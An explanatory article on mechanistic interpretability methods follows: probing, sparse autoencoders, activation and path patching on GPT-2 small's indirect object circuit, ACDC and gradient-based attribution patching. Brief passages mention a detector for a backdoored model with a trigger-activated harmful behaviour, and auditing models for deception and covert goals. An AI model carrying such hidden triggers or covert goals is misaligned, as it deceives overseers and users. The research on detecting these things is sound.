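# Tracing a language model's output back to intermediate variables nobody specified

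## What is an unanticipated intermediate variable, and why trace it from behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure. Training then adjusts billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides what the finished network will compute between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those computations by examining the inside of the network. Much of this work involves finding intermediate variables, which are quantities or concepts that a model computes from its input and uses to produce its output. Some are easy to guess. An unanticipated variable is one whose content, position or format nobody specified before the search that found it. One way to find such variables is to start from something the model did and trace its causes backward.

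### From tokens to logits

The unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular and would call for "is". To get this right reliably, a model needs something equivalent to the fact that the subject is plural, and it needs it at the end of the phrase, a few words after "keys". That fact is an intermediate variable, which shows up in the output only through its effect on the verb.

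The model first splits the text into tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and replaces each one with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Finally, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If "are" has a logit of 6 and "is" has a logit of 4, then "are" is e², or about seven, times as probable as "is".

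Nearly all current language models are transformers, built from a stack of layers. The usual way of picturing what happens in the stack goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every component in the stack reads from it and adds its own output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

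$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are what the attention and MLP layers have added so far. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Multiplying the last vector in the stream by a fixed matrix gives the logits. Because that vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed directly to the gap between the logits for "are" and "is".

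Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes a set of weights over the positions, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the vector at the current position. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They project its vector into a larger space, apply a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate there, called a neuron, and project the result back. In the cabinet sentence, an attention head might copy the information that "keys" is plural to the last position, where an MLP layer might use it to make "are" more likely. This mechanism is a guess that has to be checked against the model.

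### Superposition, features and dictionaries

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection, so a researcher usually can't find intermediate variables by looking at individual neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap.

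*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a small network that had to store five input quantities in two dimensions. When all five were usually active at once, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Rarity matters because quantities that are active together can produce false readings. Suppose the five directions are equally spaced and only one quantity is active, at strength 1. Measuring along its own direction gives 1, along either neighbour 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. A cut-off a little above 0.31 removes all the false readings. Now suppose two quantities that are not neighbours are active. Each reads only 0.19, while the inactive one between them reads 0.62, so the same cut-off misses both active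 quantities and picks out the inactive one. Packing works as long as such collisions are rare. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more room for directions that barely overlap, which makes the idea plausible for large models, though it is still a hypothesis there. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each quantity its own.

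Researchers who accept the picture look for directions instead of neurons, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that takes an activation vector $h$ (the numbers at one place in the model while it runs) and rebuilds it from a few entries in a long list of learned directions:

$$h \approx Dz, \quad \text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to zero}$$

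The columns of $D$ are the directions, and each entry of $z$ measures how strongly one of them is active. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of $z$. The penalty keeps most entries at zero. A feature is a direction or unit learned this way that is active on few inputs and often matches a readable concept. The whole set of features is a dictionary. A transcoder is a closely related model that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, and its features also form a dictionary.

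Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. People name its features afterwards by reading the passages on which each one is most active. Some features may be hard to name, so Elhage and colleagues avoid defining a feature as something humans understand. They give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, which might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist would recognise at first.

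### Probes, and why they need a label

Probing is an older way to find out what a model represents, and it takes less work. Researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the procedure. For the cabinet example, researchers would collect a few thousand sentence openings and label each subject as singular or plural. They would run the model on all of them and save the residual-stream vector at one chosen layer and token. They would then train the probe on most of the vectors and test it on the rest. If it does well on the test, the vectors contain information about grammatical number. Careful researchers also train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, to see how much of the score comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise.

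Training a probe requires sentences that someone has already labelled. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the method's built-in limits. Researchers can probe only for properties that they already believed relevant to the task and that have labelled data, which often exist only in English. He mentions one attempt to loosen the requirement, in which the method finds its own clusters of activations, but the clusters still have to help predict a property chosen at the start.

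A detector built from a broad concept can sometimes catch a specific behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a model with a hidden harmful behaviour, set off by a trigger in the prompt. Its makers used no examples of the trigger. They built the detector from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. Such a detector is useful as an alarm, but it doesn't identify the variable that set it off, and someone had to think of checking for danger before building it.

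A successful probe also leaves open whether the model does anything with the information. Plurality might sit in the vector at layer 10 as a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Researchers therefore distinguish information that is present in an activation (encoded) from information that is used, meaning that the output depends on it. To test for use, someone has to interfere with the model. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction $w$ that the probe found and deletes it from the vector:

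$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model then starts writing "The keys to the cabinet is", that is evidence that it used the deleted information, though weaker than it looks, because the deletion may also have damaged neighbouring concepts. If nothing changes, the experiment shows little, because the model may never have used the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere. Another method, activation patching, replaces an activation with its value from a different run, such as one on "The key to the cabinet", and measures the change in the output. A probe alone can't establish that something is an intermediate variable as defined above, because the definition requires that the model use it.

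These limits matter most to people who want to know what a model represents but leaves out of its text. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises a decade of probing as showing that the residual stream holds more information than the next-token predictions reveal, sometimes including the correct answer when the model has written a wrong one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of one of its own models, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) name deception and covert goals as things that safety researchers might look for when auditing a model's internal reasoning. Probes let an auditor check only for goals they already suspect. Lindsey and colleagues argue that their tracing method can reveal things the auditor had not thought of. They also acknowledge that it would probably miss much of the computation that matters for safety, so a clean result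 should offer little reassurance.

### Three ways to be unanticipated

We can call a variable unanticipated if nobody could have trained a probe for it before the search. This test is more usable than surprise, which depends on who is surprised. The plural subject doesn't count, because linguists have long labelled subject number. Neither does "Texas" as a middle step in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, since anyone who reads the question can write that label down. Other variables are harder to judge, and it helps to separate what the variable is about, where it is in the model, and how the model represents it.

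The clearest case is a variable whose content nobody anticipated, so nobody could have labelled examples of it. The content may be an ordinary concept that no one expected in that computation, or a concept people have no word for. Barez and colleagues allow for such machine-specific concepts in their definitions and say that researchers have barely explored them.

Sometimes the concept is familiar, but the layer or token that carries it is unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues report that models often store important information, such as candidate rhymes for a line of verse not yet written, on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. Few people would look there first, but they could check every position. A model with 30 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens has 600 places to put a probe, and training 600 probes is tedious but possible. In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues likewise set aside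 details such as token and layer because a computer can try them all. If somebody had the label, a variable that is unanticipated only in its position therefore fails the probe test, because a probe could have found it.

A probe could find a variable's content beforehand without finding its format. For example, a number might lie along a single direction, with larger values further out, or its last digit might lie on a circle, with 9 next to 0. If the digit lies on a circle, a linear probe trained to output it as a quantity does badly, because the digits don't fall in order along any straight line. A linear probe trained to choose among ten categories does well, because a straight line can separate each point on the circle from the others. This shows the digit is present but not that it lies on a circle, which matters for working out how the model adds two digits. More flexible probes can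 read more unusual formats, but a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the property itself from other information in the vector.

The test has a weakness, however it is worded, because once a variable has a name, it is easy to believe that one would have thought of it. Writing down guesses before the search would fix this, but researchers seldom do so. Lindsey and colleagues say they could not have guessed the mechanisms they found, but note that this is a subjective judgement, made without preregistered hypotheses or a blinded comparison.

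### Two strategies

Unsupervised search looks for variables in a model's activations without using labels or a target behaviour. A typical project trains a dictionary on activations from a large body of text, then inspects what its features respond to. A variant compares a model before and after further training to find features that have appeared or grown stronger. The search is broad because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right behaviour to study. It produces a list of features present in the activations, sometimes millions of them, but a separate investigation is needed to determine whether the model uses a given feature, and for what.

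Behaviour-anchored discovery starts from a chosen output and traces its causes backward. The output can be as small as the gap between the logits for "are" and "is" on one prompt, or it can be performance on a whole set of similar prompts. The researcher needs no labels for the intermediate variables, because a variable is relevant if it affects the output. This also saves guessing. Lindsey and colleagues observe that the effort of guessing and then probing is the difficulty of guessing multiplied by the effort of checking each guess. The method misses anything the model represents that doesn't affect the chosen output. The two strategies also overlap, since Lindsey and colleagues trace causes through features that a transcoder learned without any target behaviour. The output determines which of those features appear in the trace, and a variable missing from the transcoder's dictionary cannot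 appear as a feature of its own.

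## How does path patching show which route carried an answer?

Activation patching swaps in an activation from another run to test whether that activation affected the output. Path patching is stricter because the swapped activation can reach the output only by a chosen route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both. It explains how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and other prompts with the same structure. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

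### Swapping one activation

The test needs a clean prompt, a contrasting prompt and a metric. Here the clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John. The contrasting prompt has the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the prompt doesn't favor one answer. The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences like the clean prompt, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

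The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt again and overwrites one activation, such as one head's output at the last word, with its value from the contrasting run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered value. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to, say, 1.5, that head was supplying something the model needed to prefer Mary. Researchers also paste a clean activation into the contrasting run to see whether it brings the answer back.

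Setting the activation to zero wouldn't require a second prompt, but later layers may depend on its usual size, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. To knock out a head entirely, they replaced its output with its average over the three-name sentences. The average keeps what those outputs have in common, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name, but loses which name it is.

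### Separating the routes

A head in layer 5 might raise the logit for "Mary" directly, or it might feed a head in layer 9 that does. Activation patching measures both effects together. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain how to separate them, starting from a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total:

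$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each route from input to output. Path patching gives each occurrence its own copy:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Putting the contrasting input into $x_3$ alone changes only the route that goes through both layers. Suppose that $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input, the clean input is 1 and the contrasting input is 0. The clean output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Replacing the output of $f_0$ everywhere with its value for the contrasting input, 0, lowers the final output to 4, a loss of 8. Changing only $x_3$ lowers it to 6, a loss of 6. So $f_0$ contributes 8 in total, of which 6 pass through $f_1$ and 2 go straight to the output. The contributions of the routes don't add up this neatly in a transformer, because its layers are nonlinear.

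Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use this to test hypotheses, where a hypothesis is a list of the routes that matter. The researcher feeds a reference prompt $x_r$ into the listed routes and a contrasting prompt $x_c$ into all the others, then compares the result, $G_H$, with the untouched model:

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\right)\right]$$

This is the average unexplained effect, and $\delta$ is any measure of how far apart two outputs are. An average of zero means the listed routes were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on those prompts.

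The researchers tested path patching on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads make "athan" more likely. In the simplest account, an earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the induction head finds a token marked "N" and copies it. In a small two-layer model, the routes in this account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads did. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, including some that allow longer matches, raised this to 55.2%. The researchers then examined individual words where the hypothesis still failed. Many, such as "Newport", had appeared earlier in the text, and the researchers proposed that one head also makes such words more likely to be repeated, whatever comes before them. Adding the routes this would need raised the figure to 73.5%. Testing an incomplete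 hypothesis had led them to a function they hadn't included at the start, but a person had to read the failures to recognise it.

### Working backward from the answer

Wang and colleagues had introduced path patching in a simpler form, with one sending head and a chosen receiver. After saving the activations from both prompts, they did two more runs for each sender:

1. They ran the clean prompt with the sender's output from the contrasting run, froze every other head at its clean output, and recorded what the receiver would have received.
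2. They ran the clean prompt again, changed only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measured the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route through them, so any change that reaches the receiver came from the sender either directly or through MLP layers.

The first receiver was the last vector in the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on it. Patching three of them, in layers 9 and 10, caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average, these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

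Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and copies value vectors from the positions that match best. Path patching can treat the query, the key or the value as the receiver. Using the name movers' queries as receivers, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause, John. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention back toward the first "John".

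The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the researchers looked for whatever feeds their values at that word and found four more heads. Two attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word just after the first "John" and depend on heads that copy information from each word to the next. This brought the trace back to the words of the prompt.

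From input to output, the mechanism detects that "John" occurs twice, steers the name movers away from that name, and copies the remaining one. The circuit (a subgraph of the network responsible for one behaviour) has 26 heads in seven groups. It kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers knocked out everything else except the MLP layers, which they left intact throughout.

If the model works by detecting the repeated name, also repeating Mary's name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. They concede that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

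### Heads that suppress the answer, and heads that stand in

The first step of the search also found two heads with the opposite effect. Patching them increased the logit difference, so they normally reduce it. They attend to names just as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which here is the right answer. Few people would think to look for such heads, but the researchers found them because they had tested every head and kept the sign of each effect. They speculate that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident because training heavily penalises confident mistakes, though the experiments don't test that explanation.

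Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for copies they had missed. They knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effects. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend to one or other mention of John. One of the negative name movers even began to favour the right answer. They guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

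Backup behaviour weakens any conclusion from a small patching effect, because a head may matter a great deal and still show almost no effect if another head makes up for it. A head that does very little in the intact model can also look essential once other heads are removed. The researchers therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model stay similar when both lose the same heads. The two stayed similar after random removals and after removals of whole groups. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left them up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the original value. The model evidently uses components that the circuit leaves out.

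### A location still needs an interpretation

Path patching identified the four S-inhibition heads without any guess about their contents, but it did not show what they tell the name movers. Wang and colleagues had two ideas. The heads might send the name to avoid ("John"), or they might send a position to avoid (the place where John first appeared). The ordinary contrasting prompt changes both, so they built new ones that change them separately. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is still John but his first mention is where Mary's was. They copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from such prompts into the original run and measured the logit difference:

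| Name signal | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means the model now ranks "John" higher. Changing the position reversed the answer, whereas changing the name only weakened it. The heads therefore rely mostly on a pointer, which encodes where the unwanted name is rather than what it is. Adding text in front of the sentence made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56), so the pointer probably encodes the distance between the two Johns rather than a position counted from the start of the text.

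A probe could have tested for this pointer if somebody had thought of it. Tracing narrowed the search to four heads at one word, which made guessing much easier, but the researchers still had to come up with both guesses. They admit that they don't fully know what the two signals are.

### What the contrasting prompt hides

Patching a variable has no effect if its value is the same in both prompts, however much the model relies on it. For example, GPT-2 small tends to continue "The organization estimates that 50-" with a somewhat larger number, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to find the heads that use the first number to choose the second. Their contrasting prompts changed only the first number, so both called for a number next. The probability that the model would continue with any number was 88.1% before patching, 88.0% after patching head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6, counting from zero),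 and 88.3% after patching head 6.1.

When they added random noise to the input of these heads instead, the figures fell to 82.5% and 83.9%. The researchers suggest that the two heads help recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number. Both prompts have a number there, so swapping one for the other cannot reveal this role. That suited the researchers, who wanted to know which heads respond to the particular number. Finding out why the model produces numbers at all would require a contrasting prompt without one. Noise isn't a safe substitute, because it can put the network into states that never occur in normal use, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say they cannot tell for certain which method is more accurate.

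The choice of contrast also affects the result in the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues used two contrasts to patch the heads that detect the repeated name. Moving the first mention of John produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing which name was repeated, without moving it, produced less than 8%. A researcher using only the second contrast would have concluded that these heads hardly matter. Because the three-name sentences keep the original grammar, the circuit explains why GPT-2 small predicts Mary rather than John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

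A head can change the logits for "Mary" and "John" without changing the metric, which is the average difference between them. It may raise both logits equally, or it may help on half the prompts and hurt on the other half, in which case its effects can cancel out.

### Automating the search

Going through the heads by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the usual work into three stages: choosing a behaviour with its prompts and metric, choosing the units to study (whole heads, say, or single neurons), and running patching experiments until only the connections that matter remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third. It starts at the output and tries each incoming connection in turn, replacing what flows through it with the value from the contrasting prompt. It deletes the connection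 for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the connection. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the reduced model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and the researcher sets the threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then moves on to the components that feed the surviving connections and continues back to the input.

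GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. One run on this task kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect object task, an eight-minute run on one graphics processor returned nine heads, all in the published circuit.

ACDC missed the negative name movers except at a far lower threshold, which also let in many heads that the published circuit doesn't contain. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the criterion instead, no threshold recovered them. Deleting a head that works against the right answer improves the score, so an algorithm designed to preserve the score will remove it. Results also varied a good deal with the choice of metric and contrasting prompts. The best evidence that automation can find something new is an early study of how GPT-2 small chooses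 gendered pronouns. ACDC identified token positions that the researchers hadn't expected to matter, though people still had to work out what those positions held.

### Uses in 2026

The indirect object circuit remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because its results can be compared with earlier findings. Those published findings also make it harder to test whether an AI agent can do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads as published results.

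Researchers have also applied patching to larger models. For example, they have used path patching to find heads involved in rhyming in Gemma-3-27B, and activation patching to study written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems. The model got 84.6% right when asked to reason step by step and 8.7% when asked for the answer alone. The researchers then copied the residual-stream vector at one token of the written reasoning into the answer-only run. At least one such patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those where the written reasoning had gone wrong.

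That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every token at every other layer, which would give about 1,600 attempts per problem for 100 tokens of reasoning. When they replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The two prompts also differ in whether they ask for steps, so a patch may restore the instruction to reason rather than the solution. The results fit this reading at least partly, since patched runs that wrote out full reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that gave only a final answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues show that the pasted vectors matter, since random ones do much worse, but what the vectors contain is less clear.

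In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to activation patching. A component can look decisive because it gathers signals from earlier layers, even if the ability lies mostly in the weights of those layers. Their method keeps the prompt fixed and swaps weights between a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They compute a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. Then they copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and measure how much closer that component's activation comes to that direction. The results suggest that components in early layers supply the signal, attention heads in middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into text.

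This brings the search closer to where training changed the model, but it requires a suitable pair of models, and the researchers choose the target direction before they start. Patching the weights of every neuron one at a time would also have taken too much compute, so Sun and colleagues used a gradient estimate to screen the neurons.

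## How do gradients speed up the search, and when do they miss a cause?

Activation patching takes a separate run of the model for every component it tests, which rules out an exhaustive search of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate based on gradients and scores every component after three passes through the model. But the estimate can be badly wrong, and is sometimes zero for a component that matters a great deal.

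### Estimating a patch from a slope

Let $m(a)$ be the metric, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", as a function of one activation $a$ while the model runs on the clean prompt. The activation is $a_{\text{clean}}$ on that prompt and $a_{\text{con}}$ on the contrasting one. If $m$ is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at the clean value is enough to predict the effect of patching:

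$$m(a_{\text{con}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{con}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, in which the gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the slope. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the contrasting prompt, and the logit difference rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Patching would then change the logit difference by an estimated (1 − 3) × 0.4 = −0.8. When the activation is a vector, the researcher does this for each coordinate and adds up the results.

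One forward pass on each prompt gives both activations for every component. A single backward pass then gives the gradient for every activation, using the chain rule to work layer by layer from the metric toward the input. This is backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights. The rest is multiplication and addition. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed the method as a fast substitute for patching.

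### From scores to a circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same approximation to score the connections between components. For a connection from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$, the activation difference comes from the sender's output $z_u$ and the gradient comes from the receiver's input:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(z_u^{\text{con}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \nabla_v m$$

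The receiver's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so the same gradient applies to every sender. Three passes are enough to score every connection in GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages the absolute scores over many pairs, ranks the connections, and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit, with $k$ chosen by the researcher. Because the ranking ignores the sign, a head that makes the right answer less likely, such as a negative name mover, can rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

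Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known circuits better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. However, EAP's scores were poor estimates of the real effects. On a task in which a small model completes the documentation of Python functions, they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). For the connections with the most inflated scores, the real effect levelled off as the activation moved toward its contrasting value, so the initial slope overstated it.

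An inflated score does little harm if researchers then actually patch the top candidates and discard the ones that fail, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. A cause that scores near zero is a bigger problem, because researchers won't include it among the candidates they test.

### A cause with zero gradient

Suppose the metric is min(1, 2x), where x is one activation. The metric rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays at 1. The clean value is x = 1 and the contrasting value is x = 0, so actually patching in the contrasting value lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at x = 1 is 0 because the metric is flat there, so attribution patching estimates the effect as (0 − 1) × 0 = 0 and misses the cause.

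This failure is called saturation. Integrated gradients avoid it by averaging the slope over the path between the two values. Between 0 and 1, the slope is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the estimate is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, which is correct. For a single variable, the distance times the average slope always equals the total change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to calculate how much each input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. The paper motivates the method with a function that flattens in the same way, and proves that the inputs' contributions add up to the total change in the output.

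In practice, a computer samples the slope at a few points. In the example, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, so the estimate is −0.8. Averaging only the slopes at the two ends takes less computation, and *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) does this to find places to test sparse autoencoders. In the example, this two-point estimate equals the real effect, −1, but only by luck. If the metric were min(1, 4x), the slopes at the ends would be 4 and 0, and the estimate would be −2, twice the real effect.

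*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies this averaging to EAP in a method called EAP-IG. The method blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at each receiver. The paper uses five blends, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. EAP-IG isn't exact in the way the one-variable example is, because blending the prompts changes every activation at once, whereas a real patch changes one.

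EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, the metric ACDC uses. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every connection a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by computing gradients on blended inputs, where they are no longer zero.

To compare the methods, Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They replaced the activations on connections outside each circuit with those from the contrasting prompt and measured how much of the behaviour survived. The EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits on every task, although circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. EAP's circuits often shared most of their components with the known ones but still reproduced the behaviour less well. Leaving out one essential connection can break the mechanism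 while hardly changing the overlap. This weakens the earlier evidence for EAP, which was based on overlap with circuits found by hand.

According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP and EAP-IG both need a contrasting prompt aligned with the clean one. They therefore suit behaviours for which someone can write such pairs.

### Attention, and effects that cancel

Attention is especially prone to saturation. A head converts its match scores into weights with the softmax function, which flattens out when one position scores far above the rest. Suppose there are only two positions and the first scores 10 points higher. Its weight is 0.99995, and a small change in the score barely affects it. If the contrasting query puts the first position 10 points behind instead, its weight falls by almost 1, but extrapolating from the slope gives a fall of only 0.0009.

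Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model. Their improved method, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

AtP\* also handles components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component may raise the right answer's score directly while causing a later layer to lower it. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is +0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99, and the estimated total drops to 0.01, a tenth of the real one. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute results. When it blocks the layer responsible for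 the −0.99, only the direct effect of +1.00 remains. These near-cancellations depend heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts also helps.

AtP\* can still miss causes, so Kramár and colleagues added a check on the components it ranks low. They patch random groups of these components and compare the groups that include a given component with those that don't. If the average effects are nearly the same, that component probably does little, and the method puts an upper limit on its effect. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. Backup heads break this assumption, because patching several heads together can have a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each alone.

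### Two corrections from 2026

A straight-line estimate ignores curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, first released in June, write the error it makes as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = a_{\text{con}} - a_{\text{clean}}$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the metric, and $\delta^\top H \delta$ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If the metric were x², moving from 1 to 0 would change it by −1. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates a change of −2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = +1, which brings the estimate to −1. The full matrix would be enormous, but the correction requires only $H\delta$, which can be computed with one additional backward pass.

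Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, rather than to the component's own activation function. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They argue that AtP\* is therefore only a partial fix, although their main comparison doesn't include it.

They tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, recall of facts, and completing a range of years. Their error measure looks at the five components with the largest real effects and expresses the average error as a percentage of the range of real effects. These are some of the results:

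| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, the correction more than doubled the error, because the two activations were so far apart that curvature at the clean value was a poor guide to the rest of the path. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps fixed this. On factual recall, errors were still between 32% and 64% after five steps, and integrated gradients did no better on the three smaller models where Zhang and Wang could run them. The contrasting prompts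 for those tests replaced one token with a random one, so errors might differ with a more natural contrast.

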